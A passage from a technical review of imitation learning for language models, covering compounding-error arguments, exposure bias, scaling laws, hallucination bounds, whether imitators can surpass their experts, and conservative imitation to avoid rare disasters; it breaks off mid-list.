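Finally, the theory measures data by the number of independent demonstrations, each of a known length. Web documents copy and quote each other, and one author may have written thousands of them, so the effective number of demonstrations is smaller than the number of documents. Documents also vary in length, from a single line to a whole book.

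Even if every condition held, the bounds would be as uninformative as they were for the Walker2d network. For a model with 70 billion 16-bit weights, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (about 1.4 billion documents of 1,000 tokens each), the bound for a stochastic expert limits the reward gap to 33, but the gap can't exceed 1 anyway. We therefore have to measure what a language model has learned.

### The argument that long texts must fail

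LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a set of lecture slides, argues that autoregressive language models, which write one token after another, are "doomed". Let e be the probability that a token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. A text of n tokens is then correct with probability

(1 − e)^n

LeCun, a prominent machine-learning researcher, concludes that only a major redesign could fix this. He repeated the claim in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. Brown University (2026) reports that he still considers large language models essentially a dead end.

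With an error rate of e = 0.001 per token, the formula gives a 36.8 per cent probability of producing 1,000 tokens without an error, and 0.005 per cent for 10,000 tokens. The probability halves every 693 tokens. Halving the error rate only doubles the number of tokens a model can produce before the probability falls to the same level.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three assumptions behind the formula: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and errors are never repaired. Miranda instead models a text as either on course or off course, with some chance at each step of returning to course. The table shows the probability that such a text ends on course, with e = 0.001 throughout.

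| Chance of repair per token while off course | After 1,000 tokens | After 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.8% | 0.005% |
| 0.001 | 56.8% | 50.0% |
| 0.01 | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| 0.1 | 99.0% | 99.0% |

Any constant chance of repair stops the decline, and a 1% chance is enough to keep the text on course 90% of the time. Miranda proposes an experiment to test which model fits real systems better but reports no results.

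The repaired text still contains the mistake, so whether the repair counts as success depends on the task. If the only acceptable output is one exact string, such as a serial number, the first row applies. Bachmann and Nagarajan formalise this case. It doesn't require errors to be independent, because the probability of writing a particular string is always the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the correct tokens before it. They add that a model with a low error rate per token may still have learned the right answer, and that a program that checks the output and backtracks could recover that answer.

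Most prompts have many acceptable answers, which makes the meaning of e unclear. A token takes the text outside the set of correct answers only if nothing written afterwards could make the text acceptable. A model that writes "7 × 8 = 54, no, 56" has made a slip, but a reader who only wants the product will accept the result. If e is the rate of slips, the formula is wrong because models correct some of them. If e is the rate of errors that no later text can fix, the formula is nearly true by definition, but e is then smaller than the rate of slips, and LeCun's slides don't include a measurement of it.

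The fatal error rate needn't be constant either. If it were 1/(t + 1)² at position t, the probability of a correct text would stay above one half, however long the text. With the slower-falling rate of the learner on the cliff, 1/(t + 1), that probability would approach zero as the text got longer.

Some theoretical work assumes that errors are permanent. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) measures the distance between a model's output and a reference text, and assumes that this distance never shrinks as the texts get longer. A model violates this assumption when it detects an error in its derivation and starts again. A commenter on the forum post *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* regards such self-correction as a complete refutation, because it shows that the probability of a wrong answer can fall as the text gets longer.

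Whether mistakes are independent matters when someone estimates e by counting them. Suppose a model makes one mistake per 1,000 tokens on average. If the mistakes are independent, 37 per cent of 1,000-token texts have none. If they come in bursts of ten, a text contains 0.1 bursts on average, and 90 per cent of texts have no mistakes.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, attack the assumption of a constant rate. They divide a text into k key tokens, where errors are likely and serious, and n − k others, where errors are rare:

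P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k · (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

Dividing tokens into key tokens and others does not by itself change the predicted probability that a text is correct. With 90 key tokens in 1,000, e_key = 0.01 and e_non = 0.0001, the average error rate is 0.001 and the formula gives a probability of 37 per cent, as before. The more optimistic prediction depends on a further hypothesis, that the number of key tokens, k, grows more slowly than the length of the text, n. If k grows with the square root of n and the other tokens have no errors, a text of 10,000 tokens is correct with probability 5.7 per cent instead of 0.005 per cent. If k stops growing at 90, still with no errors on the other tokens, the probability stays at 40 per cent.

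Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured all these quantities together on one benchmark. Part of their evidence that only a few tokens are key is a finding that about 9 per cent of tokens depend on distant context. This isn't the same as the share of tokens where an error matters, because one wrong digit can ruin a calculation even if the right digit depends only on the line above.

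Another argument in the forum discussion concerns drift rather than correctness. If the model's probabilities differ even slightly from human writers' at every token, the KL divergence adds up, and a long enough generated text is unlike anything in the training data. This seems right, but it would also apply to two novelists, each of whom writes books the other would almost certainly never write. Drift does harm only if the model's predictions get worse on its own text, which experimenters can measure.

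### Measurements of exposure bias

Arora and colleagues measured how errors accumulate in text generated by the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 117 million weights. A copy of GPT-2 with extra training on Wikipedia articles stood in for the human expert. The model continued 20,000 prompts of 50 tokens each, up to a total length of 512 tokens, and they compared its probabilities with the stand-in's at each position. If ε is the average divergence between the two per token on human text, the total divergence over T tokens of generated text should lie between Tε, if errors don't accumulate, and T²ε, the quadratic worst case.

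The table shows how far the total exceeded Tε for different ways of choosing the next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, and beam search looks for the most probable sequence. Sampling draws tokens at random according to the model's probabilities, and a temperature above 1 makes unlikely tokens more common.

| Method | Excess error | Repetition of four-token sequences (human text: 0.03) |
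|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 70% | 0.81 |
| Greedy | 61% | 0.90 |
| Sampling | 39% | 0.19 |
| Sampling at temperature 1.2 | 25% | 0.16 |

Arora and colleagues describe the growth of the accumulated error as near-quadratic. Their curve may have that shape, but the error is far smaller than the worst case. An excess of 70 per cent makes the total 1.7 times Tε, whereas the worst case at 512 tokens is 512 times Tε. Errors in this experiment accumulated but stayed close to the lower limit, as they would if the model usually recovered soon after a mistake.

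The measurements also show that a model with a low loss on human text can still generate poor text. All the methods in the table use the same weights and so have the same loss on human text, but greedy decoding kept repeating phrases while sampling mostly didn't. Perplexity, which is the exponential of the average log loss, correlated almost perfectly (0.9997) with the error per token on human text but only weakly (0.40) with the error per token on generated text. One weakness of these measurements is that the stand-in expert is also a small model and may evaluate strange, repetitive text poorly.

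In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) had found less reason to worry about exposure bias. They gave a transformer prefixes to continue, written either by humans or by the model itself, and scored the continuations on quality and diversity. If exposure bias were serious, the human prefixes should have led to much better continuations, and the advantage should have grown with prefix length. The ratio between the scores for the two kinds of prefix stayed between 0.998 and 1.008 for prefixes of 20 to 60 words. Even when the researchers shuffled the words of a human prefix, the model soon returned to fairly normal sentences.

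These results conflict less than they seem to. The largest effects in Arora and colleagues' experiment came from greedy decoding and beam search, while He and colleagues used plain sampling. Their automatic scores mostly compare short word sequences with real text, so a model that returns to grammatical sentences after an error could still score well even if it gets facts wrong or contradicts the previous paragraph.

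Exposure bias also appears in newer kinds of model. In *Beyond Next-Token Alignment*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied small models trained to imitate larger ones on images and text. They found that the gap between the small models' errors on given prefixes and their errors on prefixes they had written themselves widened with length. *MemDLM* (2026) examines masked diffusion models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several passes. As generation went on, these models' loss on their own half-finished text rose steeply relative to their loss on human text with the same share of blanks. Abandoning left-to-right generation therefore does not by itself remove the mismatch.

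### Long tasks and earlier mistakes

It is hard to tell when a model has made a mistake in open-ended text. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, avoid this problem with a task that needs almost no knowledge or planning. The model gets a dictionary that maps common five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn it receives a word, looks up its number and adds that number to a running total.

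Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But by turn 15, even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in this test, with 32 billion weights, had completed fewer than half of its runs without a mistake. With a constant accuracy of 99 per cent per turn, it would not have fallen below half until turn 69. The error rate per turn rose as the task went on, which contradicts the assumption that it is constant but does not help the case of LeCun's critics.

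The experimenters then rewrote the record of earlier turns so that it contained a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Accuracy here measures whether a model updates its previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong, so mistakes carried forward from earlier turns don't explain the drop. Much larger models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free record, but their accuracy also fell as the share of errors rose.

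It makes sense for an imitator of human text to make more mistakes after a first one, because a mistake is evidence that the author is careless. Suppose 90 per cent of authors get 1 per cent of their sums wrong, and the other 10 per cent are careless and get 30 per cent wrong. Before seeing any sums, a good predictor puts the probability that the first is wrong at 3.9 per cent. If that sum is wrong, the predictor should put the probability that the author is careless at 77 per cent, and the probability that the next sum is also wrong at 23 per cent.

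That prediction is correct for human text. An exact imitator would produce careless runs only as often as people do. But a real model also makes its own mistakes, then continues as if a careless author had written them. The clone in the two-door building made the same error when it treated its own guess as evidence of what the expert knew. Sinha and colleagues similarly suggest that the training favours likely continuations over correct ones, but their experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

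"Thinking" models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before answering, didn't show the effect. The Qwen3 thinking models' accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning rewards correct answers rather than likely ones, or because the models' earlier reasoning is absent from the record and they work out each turn afresh. Removing the earlier turns helped models without thinking, which supports the second explanation. Asking those models to check their own answers didn't fully solve the problem.

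Thinking also let models do longer tasks in a single turn. Without written reasoning, even the largest models could add only about six numbers with 80 per cent accuracy. With it, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent and permanent, GPT-5's result would imply an error rate of about one in 10,000 per number. These were the leading models of 2025. The task is artificial, but Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests, including simulated shopping and household tasks.

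METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of real software tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and estimates the length at which a model fails half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) puts this length at 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and METR's tasks can't reliably measure beyond 16 hours. A model can hardly do 16 hours of work in 1,000 tokens, so this is also strong evidence against the claim that writing one token at a time rules out long, correct work.

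It is much weaker evidence about imitation. These models practiced recovering from mistakes because they were trained by reinforcement learning on their own attempts, and they get feedback by running their code and reading the error messages. A base model has neither advantage. LeCun's conclusion looks wrong for autoregressive models in general, but the results on self-conditioning are consistent with a narrower version, that a pure imitator of human text tends to go wrong in long tasks.

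### Scaling laws and the irreducible loss

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training text. The best-known form comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants chosen to fit the data. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain with an infinitely large model and endless data. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by the limited amount of training text.

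These terms correspond to the earlier split of the log loss into entropy and divergence. If E equals the entropy of human writing, the other two terms add up to the per-token KL divergence between human writers and the model.

The trouble is that nobody can observe E. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, fitted the same formula to data they had reconstructed from one of Hoffmann and colleagues' graphs and got different constants. These are the two predictions for a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens, using natural logarithms:

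| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Cost of limited size | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Cost of limited text | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Total loss | 1.94 | 1.97 |

The totals nearly agree, but the model's estimated distance from human writers is 0.25 in one column and 0.16 in the other. The true distance may be larger than both, because E also includes the loss from anything about human writing that this type of network can't represent at any size. A scaling law therefore predicts the loss well but doesn't determine how close the model is to its expert.

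Both fits show diminishing returns from more text. Halving the part of the loss that comes from limited text takes about 12 times as much text under the first set of constants and about seven times as much under the second. Small improvements can still be valuable in long tasks. Sinha and colleagues point out that if errors are independent and permanent, raising accuracy per step from 99 to 99.9 per cent increases the task length at which half of all runs succeed from 69 steps to 693. The formula behind LeCun's pessimism therefore also implies that a nearly perfect model gains a great deal from each further reduction in its error rate.

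### Facts that appear only once

Some of the loss comes from facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower bound on how often a base model gets such facts wrong. The bound depends on the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once.

Suppose the training text contains a million statements of people's birthdays, and 200,000 of them concern someone whose birthday appears nowhere else. If one of the million statements is hidden at random, there is a 20 per cent chance that the remaining text doesn't give that person's birthday. A new statement from the same source is much like the hidden one, so about 20 per cent of new statements will concern people whose birthday the model has never seen. This method of using the share of cases seen exactly once to estimate the share not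 yet seen goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good.

For those people, the model can only guess among 365 days. If it always gives a date, it gets about 19.9 per cent of all birthdays wrong, even if it has perfectly memorised every birthday in its training text. The errors are all about people who do not appear in that text, and the singletons are used only to estimate how many such people to expect.

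The model could avoid these errors by writing "I don't know", but pretraining discourages this. Authors who mention a birthday nearly always know it and state it, so the prediction with the lowest log loss spreads its probability over all the dates. Sampling from that prediction produces a definite and probably false date. The theorem reflects this by subtracting a term for miscalibration, meaning a mismatch between the model's probabilities and actual frequencies:

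error rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − small corrections

The bound's corrections cover lucky guesses and chance variation in the training text. A model that always declines to answer makes no errors, but it is badly miscalibrated as a predictor of human text. Good imitation therefore leads to false statements here, and a developer who wants fewer must train the model after pretraining to depart from the human pattern. The bound doesn't apply to arithmetic or spelling, where a learner can work out cases it has never seen.

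### The stock of human text

More text would lower the loss and add facts, but the supply is limited. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimate the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate accounts for low-quality text and for training on the same text more than once. They project that developers will use all of it between 2026 and 2032 if training sets keep growing at the same rate.

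According to LeCun's slides, a typical training set in 2024 had 10 trillion tokens, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) reports training on 36 trillion tokens, some of them written by other models. Its total is about 12 per cent of the central estimate of the stock, or 36 per cent of the lower limit. Many developers of leading models don't publish the size of their training sets, so the largest may be bigger.

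The scaling laws give a rough estimate of what the rest of the stock could add. Going from 36 trillion to 300 trillion tokens lowers the predicted loss by 0.03 with Hoffmann and colleagues' constants and by 0.01 with Besiroglu and colleagues'. Both figures are extrapolated far beyond the training runs used to fit the constants, and neither accounts for differences between kinds of text. A smaller collection of textbooks or code could matter much more for a particular skill.

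### What a low loss guarantees

A low loss does limit how much the model's next-token probabilities differ from those of human writers after a human prefix. If the model's divergence from human writers is between 0.16 and 0.25 per token, as in the table of scaling laws, a standard inequality implies that the average total variation distance is at most 0.28 to 0.35, depending on the divergence. So, on average over prefixes, the probability the model gives to any set of next tokens differs from the human probability by at most about 0.35. The actual difference is probably much smaller.

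The guarantee doesn't extend to a whole text. KL divergences add up across tokens, so the total for 1,000 tokens is between about 160 and 250. A total this large puts no useful upper limit on total variation, which can't exceed 1, and it puts no lower limit on it either. But if the divergence is spread fairly evenly over texts, someone who knew both the model's probabilities and those of human writers could almost always tell the model's text from a person's.

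The total divergence would have to be about 0.01, or 0.00001 per token, to guarantee that the model's expected reward is within 0.1 of the human level for every way of scoring a 1,000-token text from 0 to 1. The scaling law predicts that this would require about 5 × 10²² tokens of text, over a hundred million times the estimated stock, even with the more favourable constants and a model of unlimited size.

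A model's texts can differ from human text and still be good, but the loss on human text can't establish that they are. Someone has to generate complete texts, with the decoding method and at the length that users will need, and check whether the answers are right or the code runs.

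## Whether an imitator can outperform the people it learned from

A perfect imitator copies its expert's mistakes too, so it earns exactly what the expert earns. If the demonstrations come from several people, it acts as if it picked one of them at random in each situation. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transcendence* that if each person is equally likely to have produced each example, the imitator can't outperform the best person in the group, because its expected reward is the average of theirs.

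### Averaging out mistakes

One way to beat the group is to stop copying it exactly once training is over. Suppose that in some chess position 40 per cent of players find the best move, and six different mistakes attract 10 per cent each. An exact imitator plays the best move 40 per cent of the time. A model that always takes its most probable move plays it every time, as if the players had held a vote. Sampling at a temperature T between these extremes raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

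| Temperature | Best move | Each mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 4.5% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 0.4% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

The vote fails when people make the same mistake. If 60 per cent of players fall into a trap and 40 per cent avoid it, the low-temperature model falls into it every time. If one position in five contains such a trap, the model is right in 80 per cent of positions, still twice as often as the players. If more than three in five do, the model is right less often than the players.

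Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model can outplay the people it imitates by training transformers with 50 million weights on the move lists of human chess games from the website Lichess. The training data did not include the board, the rules or the players' ratings. They trained three models, each only on games by players below a maximum rating: up to 1,000 for the first, 1,300 for the second and 1,500 for the third. Each model played 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models reached ratings of around 1,500, well above anyone in their training data. At a temperature of 1, they had no such advantage. The third model never clearly surpassed the players it learned from.

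Most of the gain came from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the first model's estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they make a blunder.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to a lack of variety in its training data. A player rated 1,000 may resemble a 1,500 player who makes random errors, but the same isn't true of a 1,500 player and a 2,000 player. The moves in the higher-rated datasets did vary less in common positions. But all three models were the same size and played from move lists alone, so they may have reached the limit of what such a network can do.

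Low temperature helps when one answer is best, but in open-ended writing, always choosing the most probable token made GPT-2 repeat itself. Zhang and colleagues also caution that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could.

### Pooling what different people know

An imitator can beat every individual it learned from, even without a vote, if people mostly write about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer each answer 90 per cent of questions correctly in their own field and 30 per cent in the other's. On an even mix of questions, each scores 60 per cent. If 80 per cent of the text on each field comes from its specialist, an exact imitator scores 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30 = 78 per cent, which is also the accuracy of the combined text. The earlier proof doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that both people write equally often about everything.

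Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, give a necessary condition for this with two experts, a and b. Averaged over the test questions,

(reward of a − reward of b) · (share of text from a − share of text from b) > 0

If the lawyer and the cryptographer each wrote mainly about the other's field, the condition would fail and the imitator would score 42 per cent.

Abreu and colleagues tested several ways an imitator could outperform its experts. They built a network of facts about fictional people and places, and had simulated experts write paragraphs about them. When 100 experts each knew only 20 per cent of the facts and made independent errors, a GPT-2 model trained on these paragraphs answered over 80 per cent of questions correctly if it always chose the most probable token. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20 per cent. In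 another test, the experts' errors were not independent, but each expert wrote mostly about its speciality. With enough of these experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect, even if each expert knew only 1 per cent of the facts.

Combining facts was much harder. Suppose one expert knows who Ana's sister is and another knows where that sister works, so neither can answer the question "Where does Ana's sister work?" A model with a billion weights had learned nearly all the separate facts but answered 34 per cent of such questions correctly, compared with 20 per cent for a simple guessing rule. Its accuracy rose above 60 per cent when it first wrote down the linking name, here the sister's. This splits the question into two, each of which some expert could answer.

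These experiments isolate each mechanism, but they use invented facts and simulated experts. Abreu and colleagues note that their framework leaves out the discovery of new skills, which matters most to whether imitation can go beyond what people collectively know.

### Predicting text and writing it

In theory, a perfect imitator matches people's behaviour, but Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that this would take more than human ability, because predicting text can be harder than writing it. One of his examples is a list in which each entry gives the product of two primes and then the primes themselves. A writer can pick 7,919 and 6,841 and multiply them to get 54,173,879, but a model that reads the product first has to factor it to predict the primes.

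A model that can factor the product has a lower log loss. If writers put the two primes in either order equally often, its loss on the first prime is 0.69, compared with about 7 for a model that can only spread its probability evenly over the 1,061 four-digit primes.

Yudkowsky adds that the results section of a scientific paper depends on how an experiment turned out, and that people may spend hours on a passage, while the model must predict each of its tokens in a fixed number of steps. He also argues that predicting which error someone will make requires understanding that person, and that an actress can play the error convincingly without being prone to it herself. He concludes that the models' training task is harder than being a human.

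In the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, one critic accepts that human ability isn't enough to predict all text perfectly, but denies that this makes the task harder than being human. The critic argues that greater-than-human intelligence would also help with the tasks people face, since more intelligent people do them better. Another objection is that the lowest possible loss is a poor guide to the loss a particular network will reach. A model that never learns to factor numbers would have a higher loss on only a tiny fraction of its training text. Defenders answer that the argument was only about the incentive to predict better, which remains after a model reaches human level.

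That narrower claim seems right. It removes one reason to expect a ceiling but doesn't show that any model will outperform the people it learned from. Better prediction also doesn't necessarily lead to better answers. A model that perfectly predicts a careless author's arithmetic will reproduce the author's mistakes when it continues the text, even if it could have computed the right results. Something else, such as a prompt or further training, has to make the model use that ability.

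### Copying style without ability

Imitators can also fall far short of their experts while seeming to match them. In early 2023, several groups trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this claim with models of 1.5 to 13 billion weights, trained on up to 150 million tokens of conversations and other ChatGPT output.

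Crowdworkers rated about 70 per cent of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. Yet on tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving, training on broad collections of ChatGPT's answers brought no improvement and sometimes made the models worse. These are the percentages of correct answers on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge:

| Training | 7 billion weights | 13 billion weights |
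|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17 | 20 |
| Plus ChatGPT's answers on many subjects | 10 | 15 |
| Plus ChatGPT's answers to similar factual questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT itself scored 31. The imitators had learned its style very well. When ChatGPT used a list, the base model also used one 13 per cent of the time, and the most heavily trained imitator did 81 per cent of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57 to 98 per cent. Raters without expert knowledge or much time could easily mistake this confident tone for accuracy.

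Gudibande and colleagues argue that a model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, which uses roughly a thousand times more text than they used for imitation. Training a model to copy answers to questions it can't answer itself may even teach it to guess. This resembles imitating an expert who has information the learner lacks, since the model sees the teacher's confident answer but not the knowledge behind it. Imitation worked much better on a narrow task, where 6,000 similar examples were enough for a clear gain (last row of the table).

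### Learning from reasoning traces

Results from 2025 changed this picture for mathematics and programming. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a large model that learned to write long chains of reasoning through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Its developers then trained smaller models to imitate its output, using ordinary cloning rather than on-policy distillation. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that the smaller models based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 trained on about 800,000 examples.

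The students improved greatly at reasoning, and imitation beat direct reinforcement learning on small models. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compiles two comparisons of average benchmark scores. In DeepSeek's comparison, a student with 32 billion weights scored 71.55, while a model of the same size trained only by reinforcement learning scored 58.45. In a comparison by the French company Mistral, the scores were much closer, at 60.71 and 58.91.

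These experiments don't isolate why imitation now worked. One plausible reason is that a reasoning trace shows intermediate steps that a finished answer leaves out, so the student has less to guess. Another is that the students started from stronger base models and trained mainly on the kinds of problem they later faced, which had also helped in 2023.

The demonstrations were also better than the teacher's average attempt. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) explains that developers commonly compare traces with known solutions and keep only the correct ones. Even if a teacher solves a problem in only 30 per cent of its attempts, every trace left after this filter is correct, and a student that copied those traces perfectly would always solve the problem. The student could surpass its teacher on that problem, but only because someone had checked the answers. Problems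 that the teacher never solves drop out of the data.

Researchers still debate whether the students reason or only imitate the appearance of reasoning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) interprets their partial success on new kinds of problems as a sign that they have learned general strategies, and infers that small models can represent these strategies but struggle to discover them by trial and error. Scores on checkable problems are better evidence than the crowdworkers' ratings, but they are little help in judging the students on subjects where no program can check the answer.

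### What reward adds

Reward-based training can improve a model even when the reward comes from data that the model could have learned from directly. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) investigate why in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, using human preference data, in which people pick the better of two answers. A developer can train the language model directly to favour the preferred answers, or can first use the comparisons to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then train the language model to earn high scores.

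The second approach seems to offer no advantage. The reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons do, and the language model's own samples add none. Swamy and colleagues prove that both approaches have the same best solution if the policies and the reward models are equally expressive and training finds the optimum.

In practice, the second approach did better on a summarisation task. Both approaches started from the same model and used the same comparisons and optimiser. In the second, the language model wrote 25 summaries of each text, and the reward model picked the best and worst as a new training pair. The language model GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the second approach's summaries more often, by a consistent 10 to 12 percentage points.

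Swamy and colleagues explain the gap by the difference between checking an answer and producing one. Checking a path through a maze only requires seeing whether it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while producing one requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. If a simple rule can recognise good answers, a reward model may learn it from fewer comparisons than a policy would need. Reinforcement learning then has to search only the policies that do well under some simple rule, which is a much smaller set. Inverse reinforcement learning can have the same advantage over cloning.

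This explanation predicts that the advantage should disappear when checking is no easier than producing, and two experiments support it. With summaries of only two words, the advantage shrank to about one percentage point at most. In the other experiment, the score measured overlap with a particular human-written summary. A checker then has to know that summary, and anyone who knows it can write it out. The second approach gave no improvement in this experiment.

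Swamy and colleagues also found that a reward model much smaller than the language model picked good summaries almost as well as one as large as the language model. This supports the explanation, but the evidence comes from one kind of task and relies on a language model's judgements, so it doesn't show that the explanation holds for reasoning or long projects. The puzzle arises only when the reward comes from the same data. A program that runs code or checks a proof adds information that wasn't in the demonstrations.

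### Creating abilities or selecting them

Reinforcement learning might teach a model something new, or it might only make the model use more reliably what it already learned by imitation. One way to investigate is to measure pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. A base model that solves a problem in 2 per cent of its attempts has an 87 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. If reinforcement learning raises the success rate to 60 per cent, single attempts become far more reliable, but the base model could already solve the problem.

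*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) concludes from such measurements that the reinforcement learning methods of the time stayed within the reasoning capacity of the base model. Imitating a stronger teacher did not have this limit. A model with seven billion weights, trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. On this view, reinforcement learning selects among abilities the model already has, while imitation adds new ones.

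The DeepSeek researchers argue that a model can develop advanced reasoning strategies by itself through large-scale reinforcement learning. They tested this on Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released before the first reasoning models and so wasn't trained on their reasoning traces. After reinforcement learning, it clearly outperformed GPT-4o on competition mathematics. The strategies therefore didn't have to come from another reasoning model, but the base model may already have produced them occasionally because it was trained on human mathematics.

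The two positions are also less distinct for long tasks. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps, and the base model gets each one right half the time. It completes the whole solution about once in a million attempts, too rarely for any practical test to detect. Raising the success rate per step to 95 per cent raises the rate for the whole solution to 36 per cent. The ability to solve the problem then looks new, even though the base model could already do each step. Measurements of pass@k on small models from 2025 therefore don't establish a general limit on what reward can achieve.

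### The dispute over imitation alone

People who expect pure imitation to reach a ceiling argue that it can reproduce what humans work out in seconds, but not what they work out over weeks or months, when they learn by trying ideas and seeing which succeed. One version of this argument, from online debates about AI safety, uses the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. An imitator could study AlphaZero's progress from a beginner's level to a rating of 2,500, but those who expect a ceiling doubt that it could continue the trend to 3,500. They also doubt that an imitator of human science could keep making discoveries on its own.

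Their opponents answer that a good enough imitator would also imitate learning. If it could play about as many games as AlphaZero did, it could keep improving without copying AlphaZero's training method. They think current models' limited ability to learn from a long text is a technical problem that better methods of predicting over longer periods might solve. Those who expect a ceiling reply that whatever mechanism let the model keep learning would be doing part of the training, so the result would no longer be imitation alone. The opponents reject this if the mechanism's only objective is still to predict what a human would do next.

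The success of today's leading models doesn't settle the dispute, because their training combines imitation with reward. A fairer test would train a model only on human work up to a certain level, give it no reward, and let it read the record of its own attempts. If it kept improving past that level on problems with checkable answers, and neither voting nor pooled knowledge could explain the gain, the case for a ceiling would be much weaker.

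## Imitation without restarts and the risk of rare harmful events

Most of the guarantees so far limit the average reward a learner loses per run and assume the task restarts after every run. These guarantees are not much use when a single mistake could do permanent harm. As the earlier crash example showed, a learner whose average reward is within 0.01 of its expert's may still cause disasters 10,000 times as often. Stretching the reward scale to give disasters more weight doesn't help, because if a disaster is a million times worse than an ordinary failure, a gap of 1 per cent of the range is as bad as 10,000 ordinary failures.

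With enough data, any departure from the expert would become rare. For a deterministic expert, a million candidate policies and δ = 0.05, the sharper of the earlier bounds puts the chance of a departure below one in a million per run after about 34 million demonstrations. But this still assumes that future runs resemble the recorded ones.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, study a learner that never restarts, even during training. They contrast a driving program that gets a new car after every crash with one that has only one car. A good simulator could provide restarts, but some tasks are too hard to simulate. Their example is a sales representative who emails clients, since nobody can reset a relationship with a real client or anticipate every client's needs.

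They also object to putting a fixed limit on how bad an outcome can be. They think raising an event's probability from one in a billion to 1 per cent is much more worrying than raising it from 1 to 2 per cent, because people take care to keep devastating events rare.

### What ordinary Bayesian learning guarantees

The learner begins with a list of models of the expert. Each model gives a probability for every action after every history and has a prior weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The list can be infinite as long as it is countable, meaning that its entries can be numbered. For example, it could contain every program that computes a policy in linear time, with a prior weight that halves for each extra bit of program length. The expert's own policy must again be on the list (realizability). Let w be its prior weight.

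The ordinary Bayesian approach predicts with the average of all the models, weighted by how well each has done so far. If w is the true model's prior weight, this average gives any sequence of expert actions at least w times the probability that the true model gives it. Its total log loss therefore never exceeds the true model's by more than log(1/w), however long the sequence. For half a million equally weighted models, that is about 13. A learner that uses only the most probable model has a much weaker guarantee, with a total error of order 1/w, because the models ranked above the true one could each fail at a different step.

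A learner with a small total loss can still cause a disaster. If models with a combined weight of 0.01 predict a disastrous action with certainty, a learner that samples its actions from the weighted average of all the models' predictions takes that action with a probability of at least 1 per cent.

### The conservative imitator

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's learner instead underestimates the probability of every action and asks the expert with whatever probability is left over. At each step it does the following:

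1. It multiplies each model's prior weight by the probabilities that the model gave to the expert's past actions, then rescales the results to add up to 1. These are the posterior weights.
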